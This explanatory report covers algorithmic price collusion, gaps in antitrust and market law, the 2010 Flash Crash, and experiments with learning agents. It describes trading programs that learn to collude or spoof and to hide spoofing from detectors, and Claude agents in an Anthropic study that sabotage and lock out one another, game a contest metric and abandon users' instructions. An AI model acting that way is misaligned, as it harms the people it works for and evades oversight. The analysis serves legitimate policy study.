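A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Earlier that month, the department had defended the settlement against a group that wanted tougher enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reported that North Carolina was continuing its own case.

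Renters' class actions have produced more money. On 15 October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. The court dismissed the claims only against the defendants that had settled. According to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, a Swedish news report, these are 41 property companies, which deny acting illegally, and the case against RealPage itself continues. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, nonetheless treats the approval as the end of the litigation.

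The Justice Department has since applied the same theory to a user of the software. Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 homes, agreed in July 2026 to tighter limits than RealPage's. Under the terms in the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the company may not use a pricing product trained on other companies' data, however old, or combine data from different owners whose buildings it manages.

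This enforcement is serious, but all of it depends on confidential data or contact between landlords. RealPage's software is still allowed to use rents that landlords advertise publicly. In experiments, language models kept their prices high using little more than public price information. If landlords' programs learned to do the same from rental listings, they could still comply with the judgment. Because the federal case ended in a settlement, it is also unclear whether a court would have accepted the government's theory after a trial.

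### New laws in California and New York

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, amends the state's antitrust statute to regulate "common pricing algorithms". The term covers any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, confidential or not, to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which was probably illegal already. It creates a new offence of using or distributing one while coercing someone else to adopt its recommendations. The law also makes it easier to start a case, because the complaint need only make a conspiracy plausible and needn't include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

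Hovenkamp believes the coercion rule would have changed the result in *Gibson*, but that seems doubtful because the hotels were free to ignore the software. The easier standard for complaints might have helped the customers more, since such claims tend to fail before the customers can see any internal documents. The reach of the coercion rule may become clearer in an early case under the new law, about software that uses data from competing petrol stations to recommend fuel prices and can send the new prices directly to the pumps.

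New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents but goes further there. It applies to software that collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes the data and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations breaks the law, even without proof of a separate understanding with the other landlords. Unlike the RealPage judgment, the law does not distinguish between confidential and public data.

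Neither law covers the kettle sellers' case. If both shops happened to use the same repricing service, it might well count as a common pricing algorithm in California, but they didn't conspire and nobody coerced them. New York's law covers only housing, and even there, a landlord whose own program simply watches the listings probably isn't using a service that collects data from other landlords. Both legislatures were responding to RealPage, so they wrote rules for a shared hub, which narrowed the conduct gap for hubs but left it unchanged for separate programs.

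### Separate programs that learn to coordinate

May (2026), in *Fully automated collusion out of US antitrust laws’ reach, Utah enforcer says*, reports the most direct official admission of this gap. Matthew Michaloski, an assistant attorney general in Utah, told a conference in March 2026 that fully autonomous tacit collusion would be "a tricky one to do anything with" under federal or state antitrust law. He did not know how close such collusion was to happening, but suggested that it might be a good time to legislate once somebody could credibly observe it.

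Michaloski's reading of current law is hard to fault, but a legislature that waits for a confirmed case of learned collusion may wait indefinitely. Prices alone rarely reveal such collusion, firms have little reason to report it, and confirming a case would require investigative powers that the legislature has not yet granted.

Sethi denies that there is a gap at all. Tacit collusion between people is lawful because of the problems of proof and remedy, the argument runs, and algorithms remove both. Investigators can't run an experiment on a manager's mind, but they can examine and test a program. And a court can order a firm to stop using a collusive program without setting its prices or hiding anybody else's. Choosing such a program would then be the extra element that turns lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful "tacit agreement", a category that American courts already recognise. Sethi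 proposes a different test for each situation:

- If a programmer wrote the pricing rules by hand, experts would read the code for rules that make one firm's price depend on its rivals'.
- If the program learned by itself, experts would run it in a simulated market and see whether it regularly settles on rewarding high prices and punishing low ones.
- If rivals share a tool, economists would check whether its users' average price rises as more firms adopt it.

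This is the most serious attempt to bring the kettle case within existing law. Its point about remedies is good, because a court would interfere far less by telling the shops to replace their software than by telling them what to charge. Its weakness is proof, since Frick, Lee and others found that simulated sellers often keep prices high with little or no punishment. A test for punishment would therefore clear many of these programs, although their customers would still be overpaying.

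Simulation would also give unstable results for language models, because the prices they set depend heavily on the wording of their instructions and on which other models are in the market. Experts for the buyers and the seller could honestly disagree about whether a program colludes, because each had tested it in a different simulated market. The court would need to reconstruct the actual market, including the rivals' software and instructions. Sethi describes algorithms as following predictable computational rules, a description that fits a table of prices much better than a language model.

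The test for shared tools is more practical and resembles the comparison that produced the evidence from German petrol stations. But landlords may be more likely to buy pricing software when rents are already rising, so prices and adoption could rise together without collusion. As in any other antitrust case, an economist would have to separate this effect from that of collusion.

Sethi also faces a doctrinal problem, because Section 1 punishes agreement, and a shopkeeper who tells a program to maximise profit hasn't agreed to anything with anyone. Sethi replies that neither shared intent nor a joint decision is necessary, since the economic purpose of the rule is to prevent avoidable coordination that harms buyers. Judges could adopt that reading, but *Gibson* suggests they are unlikely to do so soon. The hotels in that case won even though they used the same software, which is a closer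 connection than the shopkeeper has with any competitor.

Hovenkamp takes the opposite view of autonomous systems. He calls software "the perfect cartel manager", but holds that algorithmic collusion still requires human participation and that liability depends on what the people agreed to do. A reader of his essay asked about companies that tell their agents only to maximise profit, and whose agents then learn from one another not to compete. On Hovenkamp's reasoning, the companies would not be liable. His view fits the statute's wording better than Sethi's does, but it would leave the buyers without a remedy.

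Justice Department officials have sounded more confident. Steptoe's *DOJ Doubles Down on Algorithmic Collusion* reports that the senior official Roger Alford warned in 2025 that AI might soon allow "autonomous algorithmic collusion", with automated cartels that need no human involvement. In 2026, Glad considered the case of a conspirator who sends an AI agent to coordinate with other conspirators or their agents, and said that "intent travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system".

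Glad's answer deals with people who use agents to hide a conspiracy, so it doesn't help with the kettle sellers, who have not conspired. He said more generally that these cases depend on agreement among competitors, and added that he was not previewing a theory on which the department would bring charges. He also suggested that a language model could itself become a hub if competitors give it confidential data knowing that the provider will train on the data and that their rivals rely on the same model. This could catch some careless firms, but not sellers whose models use only public prices.

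Glad was also optimistic about detection. Automated pricing leaves logs, and engineers, data scientists and account managers may all know about a scheme that would once have been confined to a few executives. Any of them could now earn a reward for reporting it, and the department paid its first such reward, $1 million, in January 2026. This should help a great deal with deliberate schemes. But if a program has learned to collude by itself, its engineers may believe it is just good at pricing and so have nothing to report.

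### Powers that need no agreement

Some authorities can act without finding an agreement, though the American power to do so is weak. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act contains a broadly worded ban on "unfair methods of competition". The commission has used it against Amazon's Project Nessie, an algorithm that allegedly identified products on which other shops would follow a price rise. A judge let the claim proceed in 2024 but, according to Sethi, treated the algorithm as one firm's own practice, which the act covers only with evidence of anticompetitive intent. A firm that sought only profit would therefore probably not be liable.

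The EU can also act against firms that are collectively dominant, and firms can become collectively dominant through tacit collusion. But it must also show that they abused their position, and authorities seldom win cases based on high prices alone.

Britain has a more promising tool, the market investigation. The CMA asks whether any feature of a market, including how firms behave, prevents, restricts or distorts competition. It doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law. If it finds a problem, it can order firms to change their conduct or sell parts of their business. Its predecessor, the Competition Commission, used this power against something very like tacit collusion. After a two-year inquiry, it concluded in 2014 that Britain's three largest cement producers were coordinating, and it didn't need to find an agreement between them. It made one of them sell a cement plant, restricted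 the publication of recent production and sales figures, and banned the general letters in which producers announced price rises to customers.

An investigation of this kind could cover two pricing programs that had learned to avoid a price war. The CMA could order the firms to change the software without having to decide what anyone intended. Emily Chissell, a former senior CMA official who spoke on the same panel as Michaloski, said businesses might need to monitor their algorithms even when nobody had told the algorithms to align prices. She added that firms and enforcers would have to "get into the weeds of the algorithms" to audit them.

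Germany gave its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, a similar power in 2023. After studying a sector, it can impose remedies if it finds a significant and continuing malfunction of competition, and the statute lists uniform or coordinated behaviour as one possible form. A malfunction normally counts as continuing if it has lasted for three years or kept recurring, and is unlikely to disappear within the next two years. The authority opened its first proceeding under this power in 2025, into wholesale fuel. Italy's authority gained its own version in 2023, under a decree prompted by anger about air fares to Sicily and Sardinia, and soon began an inquiry into the airlines' pricing algorithms.

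These powers come closest to closing the conduct gap, but they are slow and selective. An authority that spends two years investigating cement can't investigate every product sold online, and in Germany algorithmic collusion that lasted eighteen months might never qualify for intervention. The authority can also change only what the firms do next, so the 50,000 people who overpaid for a kettle would get nothing back.

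### What a wider ban would cost

The alternative is to make algorithmic tacit collusion illegal for everybody, with fines and damages. Sethi overstates the case for such a rule by claiming that it would have no error costs, meaning that it would not deter behaviour that is good for buyers.

Even a good test would flag many innocent firms if collusion is rare. Suppose pricing programs have learned to collude in 20 of 1,000 markets, and a test detects 90% of those cases while wrongly flagging only 5% of the other markets. It would flag 18 markets with collusion and 49 without, so nearly three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But because American damages are three times the overcharge, a cautious retailer might well drop useful pricing software rather than risk a case that depends on an expert's simulation.

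Firms that practice ordinary price matching would be the most exposed. Many shops promise to match any cheaper offer, and a program that follows this policy bases its price on a rival's, which is exactly the kind of rule Sethi wants experts to look for in the code. Customers generally like the policy because they get the lower price without going to another shop. But economists have long suspected that such promises can also keep prices up, much as matching did in the kettle market.

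A narrower ban could target programs that do more than match a rival's price, such as one that responds to every cut by pricing well below the rival for a week and then returning to the old level. A legitimate business would seldom need such a rule, so banning it would do buyers little harm. But the ban would not cover the kettle sellers, because their programs only matched prices.

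## Do financial market rules catch trading systems that collude or crash a market together?

Financial rules handle crashes much better than collusion, partly because stock exchanges can halt trading automatically. Regulators also require firms to test their trading programs and to be able to switch them off. Few other industries face rules this detailed, so finance is where sector rules are most likely to cover harms between AI systems. But regulators apply most of these rules to one firm at a time, and programs that made excess profits by jointly trading less aggressively could probably comply with nearly all of them.

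### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator.

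At 2:32 pm an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, and the firm wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the firm used a program that kept its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The firm could also have sold the contracts in one block or left the job to a human trader.

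That rule is sensible if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it didn't. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. All of those trades counted as volume. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program with a 9% rule tries to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 50,000, the program tries to sell 4,500, even though there are no new buyers.

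At 2:45 pm the Chicago exchange's system automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price soon began to recover. By then the fall had spread to shares, because traders who profit from price differences between markets were selling shares as the futures fell. Many firms' systems stopped trading, so some sell orders could only be matched with token bids that nobody had expected to use. Shares in the consultancy Accenture, which had cost about $40, briefly sold for a cent.

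The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell nearly 1,000 points before closing down 348, as MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported. At the worst point, roughly $1 trillion of market value had disappeared, though much of it came back within minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their level just before the crash, but investors who had sold at half price had to accept the loss.

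Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit". The selling program followed its instructions, and as far as anyone knows, so did most of the high-frequency programs. The crash came largely from how the programs reacted to one another, which makes it a clear case of emergent escalation. Even with full legal powers, the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, needed nearly five months to explain the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their final findings to 30 September.

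Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He had spoofed the same futures, including on the day of the crash, and American authorities said he had contributed to it. But his program had stopped a few minutes before the market reached its low, and many economists doubt that he was the main cause. He was convicted of deceiving other traders, and the interaction between the other programs remained lawful.

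### How American regulators changed the halts

American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987, but the Flash Crash didn't trigger them. In the spring of 2010, the first threshold was a fall of 1,050 points in the Dow, about 10%. At its lowest, the Dow was down 998.5 points. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have stopped trading by then, because the first threshold didn't apply after 2:30 pm and the next was 20%.

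Since April 2013 the halts have depended on the S&P 500, which covers far more companies. A fall of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens after 3:25 pm, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. On 6 May 2010 the S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its low, shortly after 2:45 pm, so the new rule would have stopped trading. It is less certain that a halt would have helped. It could have prevented some trades at absurd prices, but it could also have interrupted a recovery that began almost at once.

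Regulators dealt with the one-cent trades separately. Exchanges now block trades in a share at prices outside a band around its recent average, and pause trading in that share if its price stays stuck at the edge of the band. These pauses caused problems on 24 August 2015, when there were nearly 1,300 of them, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders struggled to value funds when they couldn't trade the shares the funds held, and regulators and exchanges had to adjust the rules again. The market-wide halts worked much more smoothly in March 2020, when the 7% threshold stopped trading on four days.

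This threshold gap was fairly easy to repair. Exchanges can see prices continuously, regulators could check the new thresholds against a known crash, and exchanges can halt trading whoever caused the fall. Regulators rarely have all three advantages with other harms between AI systems. Even in finance, the repair covers only markets where an exchange can halt trading. In October 2016, sterling fell about 9% against the dollar within minutes during early trading in Asia, then recovered much of the loss. Nobody could halt the whole market because most currency trading takes place directly between banks and other dealers. Lowering the percentage fall that triggers a halt wouldn't close this scope gap.

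### How trading programs can learn to hold back

In a crash, prices move too far. When trading programs collude, prices may move too little, so no halt will ever notice.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a new, short-lived asset trades in every period. In the main version, two speculators know exactly what the asset is worth. Noise traders place random orders, and a group of "information-insensitive" investors look only at the price and buy less as it rises. A market maker, a dealer who takes the other side of trades, sets the price. The market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders but can't tell who sent which.

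Suppose that an asset usually worth $100 is really worth $106. Both speculators want to buy it, but their buying raises the price and eats into their profit. Let d be the $6 gap and λ the amount by which each unit bought raises the price. Leaving out the random orders, if each speculator buys x units, each earns

profit = (d − 2λx) × x

Speculators who compete each buy d/(3λ), which pushes the price to $104. If they acted as a cartel, each would buy only d/(4λ), the price would stop at $103, and each would earn d²/(8λ) instead of d²/(9λ), or 12.5% more. But a cartel member could earn still more by secretly buying extra, just as a shop in a price-fixing deal could gain by undercutting the others.

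The team replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs, the same simple learners that raised prices in simulated shops. Each program knew the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, and chose among 15 order sizes. In a market with few random orders and many information-insensitive investors, the programs' profit gain (Δ) averaged about 0.75, and their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. In the example, the price would stop at roughly $103.50.

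Whoever trades against the speculators loses money. In that market, each program earned about 54 units per period and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. With larger random orders, the programs earned about the same, but noise traders bore roughly a fifth of the losses. There is also a more general harm, because prices reflect the asset's real value less accurately and the market becomes less liquid, so a given order moves the price further.

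The programs held back for different reasons in different markets. When random orders were small, they learned to punish. After a period in which the price had moved unusually far, both traded aggressively, which cut their profits. To test this, Dou and colleagues disturbed the price by adding to the random orders. A disturbance equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order had no effect on average. Disturbances of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off a similar burst of aggressive trading, which was weaker in the second period, even though neither program had stopped holding back before the disturbance. When the programs could no longer see the previous price, their extra profit fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the threat of punishment was sustaining it.

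When random orders were large, the price revealed too little about what a rival had done, and the programs didn't punish each other. They held back from heavy trading because of a flaw in how they learned. A program that trades heavily will sometimes lose a lot through bad luck. It then gives heavy trading a very low rating and rarely tries it again, so the rating stays low. After good luck, it keeps trading heavily until the results average out. Since heavy trading produces the biggest swings, the programs abandoned it too readily. When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively for a period, it earned more and its rival didn't respond, but it returned to trading less as soon as the period ended.

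Dou and colleagues call these two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Having two routes complicates any attempt to regulate the design of trading programs. Limiting a program's memory might stop it from punishing rivals, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could also make the learning bias worse.

### Is that collusion, and could it happen in a real market?

Critics object to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, counts 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in the Wharton paper and asks how there can be a secret agreement when the paper's abstract denies any agreement. This objection is mostly about vocabulary, since algorithmic collusion in the economists' sense needs no agreement. A harder objection is that large investors routinely trade less than they could, to avoid moving the price against themselves,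 and nobody thinks they owe the market faster trading. Even the competing speculators in the example stop at $104, although they know that the asset is worth $106. A lawmaker who wanted to ban the outcome at $103.50 would have to explain why $104 is acceptable.

It is also unclear how often this would happen outside a simulation. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second during New York trading hours, even 20 million would take more than three years. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them. But a program that has learned to cooperate with simulated opponents might not cooperate with a rival's program that learned elsewhere. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues say that identical algorithms help both kinds of collusion but aren't strictly necessary.

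Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, argues that the results should carry over well to real markets because a program can't tell whether it is in a laboratory. That is true, but real markets can still be very different from simulated ones. They have many more participants, and in the simulations collusion generally weakened as the number of speculators rose from two to nine. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so nobody outside the firms can currently check whether the results carry over. The work is a proof of concept, and in July 2025 its main paper, by Dou and colleagues, was still under review at the *American Economic Review*, which had asked for revisions.

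### Building a bubble together

The same researchers have since studied programs that plan ahead. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026) describes a simulated market in which the speculators are learning programs with a planning component, so they can account for how today's trades will affect later prices. The market also contains trend-following investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

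Suppose good news raises an asset's real value from $100 to $106. The speculators keep buying past $106, and the rising price attracts the trend-followers. At $115, say, the speculators sell to them, and the price drops back. Goldstein reports that the programs learned this pattern without communicating, and slides for the same talk describe the final stage as a "crash-like reversal". The scheme also works in reverse, with the speculators driving the price too low and then buying.

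This should be harder to sustain than holding back. Once the bubble is large, each speculator gains by selling before the others, and if one speculator stops a bubble from forming, the rest have little means of punishing it. The programs still got around both problems by using a more complex set of price triggers, at least when trend-following was strong. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* brought the work to a wider audience in October 2026.

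If real programs behaved like this, regulators would have more reason to worry than they would about the earlier result. Programs that hold back take a little from other people's trades, whereas these programs make prices less stable and take money from investors who believe they are following a genuine trend. Their behavior also looks much more like something the law already forbids.

### Manipulation law

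Under American law, whether trading is illegal manipulation depends mostly on what the trader intended. The Securities Exchange Act bans trading that moves a share's price if the purpose is to make others buy or sell. For futures, Congress banned spoofing by name in 2010, defining it as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. Courts can often find that intent in what people told their programmers. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader, in the first criminal trial under the ban. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy".

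If the owner had asked only for profit and the software had discovered spoofing on its own, there would have been no such testimony. Some American anti-fraud rules also cover recklessness, so a firm that knew what its program was doing and left it running might still be liable. A firm that never checked could be in a stronger position, which would give firms a reason not to check.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, in force since 2016, also defines manipulation by its effects. It covers orders and trades that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that hold a price at an artificial level. An authority can fine a trader without proving intent, although a separate directive on criminal penalties requires intent. A trader has a defence if the trade had a legitimate reason and followed a practice that the authority accepts. The regulation mentions algorithmic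 trading, and its examples include orders that overload a trading system and misleading orders that start or worsen a trend.

The table gives a rough view of how these rules would apply if nobody had told the programs to cause harm.

| Event | American manipulation law | EU Market Abuse Regulation | Market-wide halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash like that of 6 May 2010 | No | Possibly, for a firm whose orders disrupted trading | Yes, under the American thresholds used since 2013 |
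| Speculators that hold back | Very unlikely | Doubtful | No |
| A bubble built in tandem | Only if people were reckless | Probably, if the authority can link it to particular orders | Only if the whole market falls far enough |
| Spoofing that a program learned | Only if people were reckless | Yes | No |

The effects test is useful against spoofing. A false order misleads other traders whether a person or a program generated it, and the authority can identify both the order and the firm that sent it.

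It does much less about speculators that hold back, because all of their orders are genuine and push the price towards the asset's real value, though not far enough. An authority could try to argue that $103.50 is an artificial price, but it would be punishing firms for trades they didn't make. Antitrust law also applies to financial firms, but it would again require an agreement, so the conduct gap remains in both the US and Europe.

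The bubble fits the regulation's wording on trends fairly well, but proving the case could be difficult. The price started to rise on real news, and each firm could say it was buying because of that news. If each firm's orders alone would have raised the price only to $108, the authority would also have to decide who was responsible for the other $7. Some of the regulation's examples cover people "acting in collaboration", but programs that have only watched the same price don't obviously do that. Dropping the requirement of intent therefore helps the regulation cover more harmful conduct, but it can still be hard to establish which firms are responsible.

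### What firms must check before and during trading

The EU also tries to prevent disorder before it happens. Under MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, firms that trade by algorithm have had to meet detailed requirements since January 2018:

- They must test a program before using it, to check that it behaves as intended and won't contribute to disorderly trading.
- They must set limits on the price, size and number of orders, which block an order before it reaches the exchange.
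- They must monitor trading in real time, and their systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem.
- They must have a kill switch that can cancel all of their outstanding orders immediately.
- They must review their systems every year, and check that these can cope with twice the busiest trading of the previous six months.

These rules are well suited to an accident inside one firm. In August 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker, installed new software incorrectly and lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Proper testing or a quick shutdown would have prevented most of the loss. The SEC fined Knight under a rule on order limits that it had adopted a few months after the 2010 Flash Crash. Limits might also have helped in that crash, since the selling program ignored the price.

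Programs that have learned to collude would probably pass all of these checks. They behave as intended, send orders of ordinary size and make steady profits, so nobody has a reason to use the kill switch. A kill switch can also make a crash worse. If 20 firms each prudently switch off their programs, the remaining sellers lose 20 possible buyers. Something like this happened in 2010, when so many systems stopped trading that some shares had almost no real bids left.

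The rules also don't require anyone to test how one firm's program behaves alongside another's. European exchanges must offer test environments that imitate live trading, including disorderly conditions, but these needn't contain rivals' actual programs, which are trade secrets. Goldstein argues that studying each algorithm in isolation isn't enough, because each one learns from an environment made up largely of the others. A firm could therefore test its program carefully and honestly and still not know what it will do in the market.

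Some monitoring does cover more than one firm. Exchanges watch all the orders they receive and must report suspicious ones. European transaction reports identify the algorithm behind a trade. After the Flash Crash, the SEC ordered American exchanges to build a shared database that tracks orders for shares and options across markets, though it doesn't cover futures, where the crash began. These records should make it much quicker to reconstruct a crash. They are much less useful for finding collusion, because an algorithm's identification number doesn't reveal how the algorithm learns or whether a rival's program uses the same underlying model.

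### Warnings about similar models

Financial authorities have become more openly concerned about many firms relying on similar AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that a small number of widely used models could lead firms to adopt the same investment strategies and so buy and sell together, as Gizmodo reported. The bank also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates central banks and regulators from the major economies, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI and lacked good data on which firms used which systems.

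American regulators had worried about collusion more directly. Dou and colleagues recount that Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until January 2025, said machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. Outsiders can't test this claim because there is so little public data on traders' algorithms.

Similar models could cause both herding and collusion, but the two call for different responses. If many programs sell at once because they interpret the news in the same way, a trading halt gives people time to step in, and authorities can prepare by finding out how many firms depend on each model. A halt doesn't help when similar programs collude by holding back from competing, because there is no sudden event to stop. Buying a popular model doesn't break a rule in either case, and each firm may have chosen it only because it was the best available.

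### Programs that learn to spoof

Spoofing is a useful test of whether technical monitoring could fill the gap, because researchers know what it looks like and have tried to stop it. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) reviews simulations in which trading programs discovered spoofing. One program, whose only goal was profit, learned to spoof as long as it could place and cancel orders. Another, which generated orders by imitating patterns in data, also learned to disguise its spoofing as normal market making.

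Researchers found a remedy in both cases. They trained the second program against a spoofing detector, and it eventually had to behave like an honest market maker to avoid detection. For the profit-seeking program, they added training feedback that discouraged actions resembling known spoofing, which made spoofing much less common. So a firm that tests for spoofing can do something about it, and a firm that didn't try would be hard to defend.

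Kurshan and colleagues propose using such detectors at several levels. One would monitor each program, and another would analyse all of a firm's orders together, in case several programs spoof together in ways that no single program's orders would reveal. A regulator would run a third on anonymised data from many firms and alert human investigators to suspicious patterns. Independent auditors would check the whole arrangement. The regulator's detector is the most valuable addition because it could catch schemes spread across firms.

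The proposal is still a design. The paper says its case study shows the controls isolating harmful behaviour in real time, but the case study describes where existing detectors might fit and doesn't test them together. Those detectors were also built to find known patterns. Researchers can train a detector on examples of spoofing, but there are no confirmed real examples of trading programs that learned to collude by keeping their orders small. A detector trained on simulated examples would have to distinguish such programs from cautious investors who place small orders for legitimate reasons.

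## How do AI systems escalate a conflict or exhaust a shared resource?

A conflict between AI systems escalates when their responses to one another keep getting stronger. In 2011, for example, two simple programs drove up the price of a textbook on Amazon. A shared resource runs out when each system takes an amount that would be harmless if the others took less.

### The $23.7 million textbook

In April 2011 two sellers were each asking over a million dollars for a new copy of the out-of-print textbook *The Making of a Fly*. Used copies started at $35.54. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how he worked out the sellers' pricing rules by watching the book's Amazon page for days.

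Once a day, the seller profnath slightly undercut its rival, bordeebook, by setting its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't own a copy. If a customer ordered from it because of its better reviews, it would have to buy the book from profnath, so it had to charge more than profnath did.

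Each rule makes some sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a day (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268), doubling them about every three days. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), the higher price reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed. Profnath's price fell to $106.23 the next day, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. If both sellers had then kept the old rules, the higher price would have returned to $23.7 million in 51 days.

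The same calculation works for any two systems that respond in proportion to each other. If one responds with *a* times what it receives and the other with *b* times, each full round multiplies the size of the responses by *a* × *b*. The responses grow without limit if that product is above 1 and die down if it is below 1. If more than two systems respond in a circle, the product includes all of their factors.

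Examining one system's rule is therefore not enough to tell whether a spiral will follow. Profnath undercut its rival every day, as competition authorities normally want sellers to do, but the price still rose.

Conflicts can escalate in the same way. Suppose companies A and B run automated defences that probe each other's networks. A's defences answer every 10 hostile probes with 15, while B's answer every 10 with 8. Although B always sends fewer probes than it received, each round multiplies the number of probes by 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2, so after ten rounds there are about six times as many. If A answered with 12 probes instead of 15, the multiplier would be 0.96 and the exchange would slowly fade. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson used a similar condition in the 1930s to model arms races. In his model, a race escalates without limit if the two countries' reactions to each other outweigh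 the restraint from the cost of arming.

A price limit on either side stops the spiral. If bordeebook's software had capped its price at $200, profnath's price would have settled at $199.66. If profnath had set the $200 limit instead, bordeebook's price would have settled at $254.12. Eisen notes that neither program had such a limit. A limit needs no cooperation from the rival and, like a trading halt, works regardless of who started the spiral, but it doesn't bring the price back to a sensible level.

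### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Most conflicts can't be measured by a single number like a price, so it is harder to say where the limit should be. Anthropic, whose pricing game ended in collusion, also studied what agents do when their instructions clash. In each run, three copies of one Claude model worked on separate virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. All three had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth machine, but each had to use a different programming language. The agents didn't know about one another at first. Anthropic observed them for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

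With every model, the agents quickly and wrongly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another by shutting down rival programs, blocking accounts and disguising harmful code as somebody else's. An agent only trying to protect its own work could easily look like an attacker to the other two.

Some runs ended when one agent took control by force, and others when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on how to resolve the conflict, often after apologising, cleaning up their harmful code and asking for a human to step in. Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%). Sonnet 5 had the next-best record, according to *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's commentary on the study. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were still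 unsettled after four hours.

Newer models seem better at making peace, but the 98% figure overstates how well Mythos 5 did, because Anthropic also counted runs in which one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. In a company's live systems, the lockout might have done damage before it was reversed. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner.

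A truce between agents can also be bad for the people they work for. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. In one run, the Rust agent proposed the contest because it expected to win, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog commentary, argues that the agents made a successful truce but failed the users who had delegated work to them. That seems right, since nobody had authorised the agents to decide whose instructions to follow.

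The experiment can't show how common such conflicts are. The researchers wrote the incompatible instructions themselves, gave the agents administrator rights and tested only Claude models. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design, but it doesn't describe that case.

It does suggest where to put a limit. An agent without administrator rights can't lock anyone out, so the conflict can't go as far, much as a maximum price would have stopped the booksellers. The blog commentary recommends restrictions that the agents can't rewrite, and points out that a coordinator with real authority could have picked one language before work began. A job title doesn't create that authority. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, appointing one of them chief executive made little difference. A company can restrict and coordinate its own agents, but if the three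 agents had belonged to three companies, perhaps nobody could have restricted and coordinated them all.

### How agents exhaust a shared resource

Agents can also do harm without hostility, if each takes too much of a shared resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim to test whether language models avoid this. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and can discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses for good.

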